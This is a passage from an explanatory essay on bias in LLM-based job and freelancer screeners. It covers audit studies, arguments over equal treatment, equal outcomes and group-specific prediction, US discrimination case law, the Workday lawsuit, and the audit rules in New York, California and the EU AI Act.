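Which group ended up in which jobs varied from run to run, which suggests that the models formed their preferences during the game rather than in training. Newer and larger models sorted the groups more than their predecessors did. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times Claude 3 Haiku's when both answered directly. Models that did better on BBQ, a standard test of social bias, tended to do worse in this game, so a good result in an ordinary audit does not rule out this kind of sorting. *Your AI Bosses Are Still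 Prejudiced*, a 2025 study of LLM-based multi-agent systems, also reports stereotypes that emerged as models interacted.

In the main experiment, it was reasonable for the models to repeat a successful choice, because all the groups were equally good and the instructions didn't ask for an even spread. But the models barely learned the differences between groups when there were some to find. In another version, each group had its own best type of job, with success rates from 75% to 90%. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash afterwards which group was best at each type. The models were right 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Doubling the number of rounds to 80 didn't help.

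More information about the candidates helped. In a version about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.42 for hair colour and the shape of a tattoo. Even with age and education, Gemini and Claude stayed at around 0.7. Making diversity part of the goal was the most reliable remedy, and it brought almost every model except Gemini below the level of random assignment. Telling the models to be fair was less effective. Wu and colleagues note that rewarding diversity can reduce the number of successful hires if groups really differ.

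This is the most direct evidence that LLMs can increase inequality over time, and they increased it more than people playing the same game did. But the game differs from ordinary screening in ways that probably exaggerate the effect. The applicants had no résumés, only a group label, and the model was told immediately how each hire turned out. A typical LLM screener scores each application separately and gets no feedback on who succeeded. The result applies better to an AI agent that keeps a memory of its past hires, or to an employer who puts examples of successful employees in the prompt.

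### Why differences might fade

Recruiters don't always follow the score, which can narrow the gap between groups. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research in which applicants ranked in the bottom half made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time when there were fewer applications to read. Suppose a screener recommends 50% of men and 45% of women, and recruiters shortlist 60% of the people it recommends and 25% of the others. The final rates are 42.5% for men and 40.8% for women, so the ratio of women's rate to men's rises from 0.90 to 0.96. The gap narrows this way only if recruiters are not biased in the same direction as the model, and not when thousands of people apply and no one reads the applications with low scores.

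Employers can also learn from how people perform. If a screener is too harsh on women with a weak reputation, the women who get through should do better than their scores predict. But an employer would need about 900 hires from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as that between success rates of 80% and 85%. A large platform could collect that many, but most employers couldn't. And nobody learns how the people the screener rejected would have performed. Pallais identified this problem, as did Wu and colleagues.

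When many firms use a screener that mistakenly underrates a group, competition can help, because a firm that ignores the score can hire good people its rivals have overlooked. This no longer works once the standard has led fewer members of the group to train, because the low scores are then accurate. Coate and Loury left competition between employers with different beliefs out of their model, and they suggest that government action could speed up the change even where market forces are already helping.

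Models also change much faster than careers. Google has already shut down the version of Gemini that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, and Gao and colleagues found that the average racial gap reversed between GPT-3.5-turbo and most of the newer models. A penalty that changes direction every few years can't keep adding to the same group's disadvantage. People who missed a first job under the old model still start behind under the new one, though the freelancer example suggests they could mostly catch up if they kept applying.

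Finally, differences in opposite directions can cancel out at one stage of a career, as well as in an average. The two largest differences for Arab men at Malt were greater leniency about limited experience and a harsher penalty for having no projects. These nearly cancelled out for a man at the very start of his career. If he gained experience elsewhere before joining the platform, he would lose the benefit of the leniency but keep the harsher penalty until he won his first project.

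## Can different standards for different groups be justified or lawful?

In the Malt experiment, Gemini deducted about 6% more from Arab men than from European men for having no projects. That might reflect a prejudice or a quirk of the names, or it might be an accurate prediction, if clients were less satisfied with untested freelancers from that group. Some people think identical applications should get identical scores whatever the explanation. Others care more about whether groups end up with equal results, and others would accept any weights that predict performance well. US law mostly follows the first view and gives the second a limited role, which is now disputed.

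### Treating identical applications identically

The main argument for this position is that applicants don't control their groups' statistics. A woman with little experience has done nothing to deserve a different penalty from a man with the same record, even if women in her situation turn out differently from men on average. The rule also protects everyone in the same way, so the newer models violate it by favouring Black and female names as much as GPT-3.5 did by favouring White and male ones.

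It also has the practical advantage that anyone with access to a screener can swap the names on an application and see whether the score changes, without knowing who would be good at the job.

The strongest objection is that identical applications can have different histories. Suppose two freelancers have no reviews, one because he has just joined the platform and the other because clients kept rejecting him over his name. A screener that deducts 1.2 points from both treats their applications identically, but the earlier discrimination puts the second man at a disadvantage again.

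### Equalising outcomes

Supporters of equal outcomes argue that if experience, reputation and schooling partly reflect past discrimination, a single standard passes that discrimination on. Requiring similar selection rates would stop this, and in Coate and Loury's model it can also restore a disadvantaged group's incentive to train. It also makes the employer responsible for finding a fairer method. The employer can inspect and change the screener, but applicants usually can't.

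If one group currently has fewer qualified applicants, equal selection rates can require an employer to reject a better candidate from the other group. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, describes this as a conflict between individual and group fairness. He adds that when groups differ in the share of their members who are suitable, no imperfect screener can equalise every kind of error between them, so someone has to choose which errors to leave unequal.

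Equal outcomes don't necessarily require different standards, though. An employer could halve the deduction for having no projects for all applicants. This would shrink any gap caused by one group having fewer projects, and two identical applications would still get the same score. Someone who wants equal outcomes therefore has a reason to prefer different standards only if no single standard gets close enough.

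Current models don't seem to follow either principle. Rozado had 20 of them choose between a man and a woman in 12 situations where being chosen was good, such as a promotion, and 12 where it was bad, such as a layoff. He gave each model every pair of documents twice, swapping the genders the second time. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time for good outcomes and 48.7% of the time for bad ones. Equal treatment would have produced 50% in both cases. A deliberate policy of helping women would presumably have protected them from layoffs about as much as it helped them win promotions.

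### Predicting performance separately for each group

The third position is that a screener should predict who will do the job well, and should use different weights for different groups if this makes the predictions more accurate. Psychologists use the term differential prediction when the same score predicts different performance for different groups. *Test Bias* (Cleary, 1968) studied whether an admissions test predicted the grades of Black and White students at three colleges. It gave the classic definition of a biased test, which is one that consistently predicts worse results for a group than its members achieve.

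At two of the colleges, Cleary found no significant difference between the groups' regression lines. At the third, a single line for both groups predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. The test was therefore not biased against Black students in this sense, regardless of any gap in average scores.

A credential can mean different things in two groups. Suppose half the freelancers in each of two groups, A and B, have a track record on a platform. Clients have hired from group A largely on merit, so its members without a record tend to be less able. But clients have often ignored good people in group B, so a missing record there is weaker evidence of low ability.

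| | Group A: share who would succeed | Group B: share who would succeed | Prediction from one standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| No track record | 50% | 70% | 60% |

If the groups are the same size, the best single standard deducts 20 points for a missing record. This underrates newcomers from group B by 10 points and overrates those from group A by 10. If the employer wants at least a 65% chance of success, it will reject all newcomers, including those from group B whose true chance is 70%. Separate standards would deduct 30 points in group A and 10 in group B, so the employer would hire the group B newcomers.

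In this example, different standards help the group that clients had overlooked and give the employer better hires. But a newcomer from group A with the same application is now rejected because of his group. The same argument would also justify penalising group B more harshly if a missing record predicted worse results in that group. Someone who accepts separate weights only when they help a disadvantaged group is relying on the case for equal outcomes.

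Predictions based on a group can also be accurate because of how the group was treated earlier. In Coate and Loury's model, low expectations of a group can be self-fulfilling. Often a better option is to use information about the individual instead of group membership. The platform could count how many projects each freelancer has bid for, since a freelancer with no record may have made 50 failed bids or joined yesterday. That could recover some of the accuracy lost by ignoring the group, with one rule for everybody.

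Research on employment tests has usually found that the slope relating test scores to job performance differs little between Black and White workers, and that a common regression line overpredicts Black workers' performance. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010) challenged both findings in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*. Their simulations suggested that small samples and unreliable measurements had led researchers to miss real differences in slope and to exaggerate the overprediction. The findings therefore aren't fully settled, even for conventional tests.

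### The missing performance data

To justify a slope difference in an LLM screener this way, a researcher would need the following for the same people:

- the application as the model read it, and the score
- the applicant's group
- a measure of later performance that isn't itself prejudiced
- enough people who were hired despite a low score

The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because employers don't see how the people they reject would have performed. In the example, a missing record lowers success by 30 points in one group and 10 in the other. A researcher would need about 150 hires in each of the table's four cells to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between these effects. Detecting a difference a quarter as large would take 16 times as many hires, or roughly 2,400 in each cell.

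No LLM audit discussed so far has these data. Many, including Gao and colleagues' audit, used invented applicants. Anzenberg and colleagues had real candidates but measured success by employers' decisions rather than job performance. Jabarian and Henkel followed people into their jobs but had no AI scores to compare with the results. Bommasani and colleagues, who studied systems other than LLMs, had no performance data either.

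Malt could come closer than most to testing whether the harsher penalty for Arab men is accurate, because its clients review freelancers after a project. It could check whether Arab men's first projects go worse than their profiles predict. But if some clients are prejudiced, their reviews will be too, and the penalty would look more accurate than it is.

### One policy for mothers and another for fathers

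Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars US employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court considered something very close to a slope difference in one of its first cases under the law.

In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that Title VII doesn't permit one hiring policy for women and another for men when both have young children. Martin Marietta, a manufacturer, turned away women with pre-school-age children but employed men who had them. Women made up 70% to 75% of applicants for the job Ida Phillips sought and 75% to 80% of those hired, so their selection rate was at least as high as men's. An audit that compared only average selection rates would have missed the policy.

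The justices sent the case back to the lower court to consider whether family obligations were "demonstrably more relevant to job performance for a woman than for a man". If so, the company might be able to use Title VII's exception for cases in which sex is a genuine occupational qualification. This is an argument from differential prediction, and Justice Marshall objected that it would let employers rely on stereotypes about women's role. The Court has since interpreted the exception narrowly, and Title VII has no such exception for race.

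In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court went further in rejecting group-specific prediction. The department required women to pay 14.84% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. Although nobody disputed the statistics, the Court ruled against the department because Title VII protects individuals and many women don't live as long as the average man. Good performance data would therefore probably not legally justify a screener that deliberately used different weights for men and women.

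It is harder to say how these decisions apply to an LLM's unplanned slope differences. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Court asked whether the employer would have made a different choice if the employee's sex had been different. Swapping an applicant's name tests almost exactly this, if the swap changes a decision and not only a score. The Court also rejected the idea that mistreating some men can make up for mistreating some women.

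But the employers in these cases chose their policies, while an employer that buys an LLM screener may not know that it penalises groups differently. Claims of unequal treatment ("disparate treatment") generally require intent. An employer that learned of the difference and kept using the screener would be in a weaker position, though it is unclear how courts would treat this.

Title VII also protects employees, not independent contractors, so it wouldn't cover most freelancers on a platform like Malt even in the United States. Section 1981, another federal law, prohibits intentional racial discrimination in contracts, including freelance ones.

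### An unequal step with equal results

Connecticut required employees who wanted a permanent promotion to supervisor to pass a written exam. Black candidates failed more often than White candidates. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates who passed than of the White candidates who passed, and argued that the final result cancelled out the exam's effect.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ White rate |
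|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 54% | 80% | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 23% | 14% | 1.70 |

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court rejected this "bottom line" defence by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the Black employees who had failed the exam got no benefit from the promotion of others, and that they were entitled to compete under job-related requirements. The dissenters argued that courts should judge a claim based on group statistics by the result for the whole group.

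The majority's reasoning fits hiring that uses an LLM as one of several stages. If the model rejects too many women, an employer can't defend those rejections by pointing out that interviewers later favoured the women who remained.

It fits less well when the offsetting penalties are inside one score, because the Court looked at the exam as a whole and not at each question. Since 1991, Title VII has required plaintiffs to identify the particular practice that causes a gap, but it lets them treat a process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis. A court might well treat an LLM's score as a single practice, and equal pass rates would then defeat a claim based on statistics alone. An applicant harmed by one of the penalties would have to rely on *Phillips* instead.

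### What an employer may correct

In the 1980s, the US Employment Service converted aptitude test results into percentiles within each applicant's racial group. Two people with the same answers could therefore get different scores. Congress ended this practice with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which prohibits employers from adjusting scores, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering results on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

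The Act doesn't define "employment-related test". Pymetrics' games seem to qualify, because applicants perform tasks and receive a score. It's less clear whether an LLM's rating of a résumé does. An employer can apply a cutoff to the rating, as with a test score, but the applicant hasn't taken a test, and few people would say that a recruiter who ranks résumés is giving one. No court appears to have decided whether LLM scores count.

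Whatever the answer, adding points for women or Black applicants would usually be unequal treatment under the rest of Title VII. The Supreme Court has allowed some voluntary affirmative action in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, rescinded its guidelines on such programmes on June 30, 2026. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that this doesn't reverse the two decisions. But Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains that employers can no longer defend themselves by saying that they relied on the guidelines in good faith. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court confirmed that members of majority groups don't face a higher standard of proof, so a White man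 whom a screener passed over because of his name has the same kind of claim as anyone else.

Employers still have ways to correct a slope difference. The invented screener gives a man with a weak reputation 7.0 and a woman with one 6.6, and it gives a man with low experience 6.0 and a woman with low experience 6.4. An employer could add 0.4 to the scores of women with weak reputations and subtract 0.4 from those of women with low experience, which is the kind of adjustment the 1991 Act prohibits for tests. Or it could score every application under both a man's and a woman's name and use the average, so that everyone with a weak reputation gets 6.8 and everyone with low experience gets 6.2. Both methods would equalise the scores, but the second, like removing names, applies one procedure to all applicants.

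Case law offers some support for the second approach. In *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), a county had chosen which sections of a police exam to count, partly to reduce the racial gap in scores. A federal appeals court allowed this because the county scored every candidate the same way.

The timing of a change can also affect whether it is lawful. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few minority candidates would have been promoted. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this discriminated against the firefighters who had done well, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have been illegal. The Court added that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to make it fair to all groups. An employer therefore takes less legal risk by testing a screener and changing the prompt before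 applications arrive than by rewriting a shortlist after seeing who is on it.

### Disparate impact under pressure

Even a single standard can be illegal if it produces a large gap between groups for no good reason. The Supreme Court recognised this rule, known as disparate impact, in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. Once a plaintiff shows that a practice causes a gap, the employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer's purpose with a smaller gap and that the employer refuses to adopt.

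Disparate-impact doctrine is the law's main response to composition gaps such as those at pymetrics, and the part of the law that comes closest to the case for equal outcomes. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Failing the rule doesn't prove discrimination, and an employer that passes it can still be held liable.

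In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. The order couldn't repeal the statute, and applicants can still sue. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. According to Mondaq, the department would presume that selection procedures are job-related and hold employers liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices.

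Former agency leaders disagree. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they argue that decades of Supreme Court decisions treat the two parts of Title VII as compatible. They also criticise the department for relying on a separate opinion by Justice Scalia in *Ricci* that no other justice joined.

The EEOC plans to rescind the part of the Guidelines that interprets Title VII. National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC does not seem to have held a final vote by early December. The four-fifths rule may soon lose much of its official standing. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring anyway,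 because they could still be liable for disparate impact.

AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission* describes an enforcement plan that puts disparate treatment ahead of disparate impact. Federal officials are therefore less likely to pursue a composition gap, but a screener whose decision changes with the applicant's name is closer to their stated priority, including one that favours women or Black applicants.

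### The Workday case

The most prominent US lawsuit over automated screening is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley and three other applicants say that tools from Workday, a maker of HR software, discriminated against them and people like them. They argue that Workday is liable as an agent of the employers that use its tools. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let claims based on this theory proceed.

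Mobley's claims that survived the early rulings concern disparate impact by race, age and disability. In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join the age claim as a group. HR Dive reported that she held in March 2026 that the federal age discrimination law covers job applicants. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims.

On June 22, 2026, Judge Lin allowed claims under California's anti-discrimination law to proceed because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Companies in California could therefore be liable under that law to applicants who live elsewhere. She also allowed a claim that the tools use medical leave and similar patterns as signs of illness. She dismissed a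 new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs hadn't asked permission to add it.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10, Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request to represent nationwide classes, which it says could include millions of people. Workday also asked the judge to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age-discrimination claim. It says that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of them, and that each customer decides whether to turn those features on. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

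No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate, and the case may not provide good evidence on the question. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data didn't include it, and gave no opinion on causation. Workday also says the plaintiffs report the same mix of rejection and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison is too crude to show that the software doesn't discriminate, since most applications fail with or without it. But comparing selection rates by group across the two sets of employers would come closer to a human baseline than most audits of models do.

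The case also doesn't test slope differences, because the plaintiffs' claims are about the tools' overall effect on groups. Nobody has to show that a particular weakness counted against one group more than another.

### What auditors have to measure

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is the most specific of the rules on automated hiring. Before using a covered tool, an employer must have an independent bias audit from the past year and publish a summary of it. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The law sets no minimum ratio, and it doesn't require an audit for age or disability, two of the main issues in the Workday case.

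The invented screener would have a perfect published impact ratio of 1.00 with the original mix of applicants, because men and women are equally likely to score above the median. The ratio would be the same even if the employer then used a cutoff that far fewer women than men pass. It is still 1.00 if 70% of the women have a weak reputation, even though the women's average score is then lower than the men's.

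Enforcement has been weak too. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but in December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies. The city's own review of the same companies had found one.

California regulations that took effect in October 2025 confirm that the state's anti-discrimination law covers automated decisions and require employers to keep the relevant data for four years. They don't require bias testing or prescribe a calculation for it, but a court can consider whether an employer tested, how good and recent the tests were, and how the employer responded to the results. This gives employers some reason to look beyond averages. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports that lawmakers are considering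 further testing requirements.

The EU AI Act classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The heading for this category also mentions access to self-employment, so it seems to extend to freelance platforms. Providers have to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, declare how accurate the system is, and document how they measured potentially discriminatory effects. The Act doesn't specify a metric or threshold. These duties were set to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest.

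| Rules | Required measurement | Would it detect a slope difference? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Impact ratios by sex, race and both combined | No |
| California | None, but voluntary tests count as evidence | Only if the employer chooses a suitable test |
| EU AI Act | Accuracy and possible bias, with no set metric | Only if the provider chooses a suitable test |

A suitable test would swap the names on real applications and report the change in score separately for each weakness. New York's rules only set a minimum, so an auditor there could add this test today. It would also suit Europe, where many employers have no record of their applicants' ethnicity, because the auditor assigns the names and doesn't need to know anyone's group.
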